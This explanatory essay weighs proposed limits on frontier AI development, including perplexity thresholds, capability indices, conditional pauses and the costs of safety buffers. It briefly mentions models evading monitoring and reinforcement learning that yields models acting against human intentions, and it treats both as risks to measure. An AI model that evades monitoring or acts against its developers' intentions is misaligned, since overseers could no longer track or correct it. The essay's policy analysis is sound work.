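A company that pauses alone may fall behind. In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case for theirs, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Shared limits could solve this problem if everyone could measure them.

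In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point if developers can move a limit whenever they reach it, but the limit would constrain them if they first had to meet a specific condition, such as finding a better way to monitor a model's reasoning.

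Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. When a model reads a passage, it gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Lower perplexity is better. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. Developers could therefore use a general measure like perplexity as a warning where no specific test exists.

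Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum of −ln p is 910 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. The second model would seem far past the limit although it was no better. Developers could avoid this by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead.

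Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's loss figures. He values loss as a research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But he argues that loss alone would be a poor limit.

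His main objection is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). That gap equals more than a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

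Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. This evidence supports his concern, but it doesn't show that a model of the same ability would be safer if it learned more from pretraining.

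He recommends that developers also track a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would fill the largest gap in the original proposal. Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two may not disagree much.

Neither perplexity nor a general capability score would reliably catch a jump in a single domain. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers had agreed to stop for new safety checks every five points, Astra might not have triggered one. Yet Astra succeeded at "Zero Energy" in every completed attempt, while Sol never did. Developers would therefore need separate tests for cyberattacks and other specific dangers alongside general limits.

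### What a wide buffer costs

A wide buffer produces more false alarms. Suppose a company tests twelve versions of its models in a year and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the company has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Each one can delay useful work, and after several, staff may respond more slowly to a real alarm.

Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The company says the stricter security requirements for its research systems caused "great cost and delays".

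Restrictions can hurt the defenders they are supposed to help. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In August, while Astra was delayed, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, while the ordinary version of Sol answered 1.5%.

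Waiting too long to release a model could leave defenders worse off than attackers. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If a company withheld a model from everyone for a year, attackers could probably download a similar one before defenders got access to the original. Giving vetted defenders early access reduces this problem, although each additional user is another possible source of a leak.

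A company can also make a wide buffer cheaper by starting with inexpensive measures. In the earlier example, the company could switch from testing every six months to testing every month once a model reached the 2.2-hour warning level. Ability could then grow less between tests, so even with the same allowances for weak tests and a sudden jump, the company could put off expensive safeguards until the time horizon reached about 4.6 hours. That would be five months later if ability kept doubling every 4.7 months.
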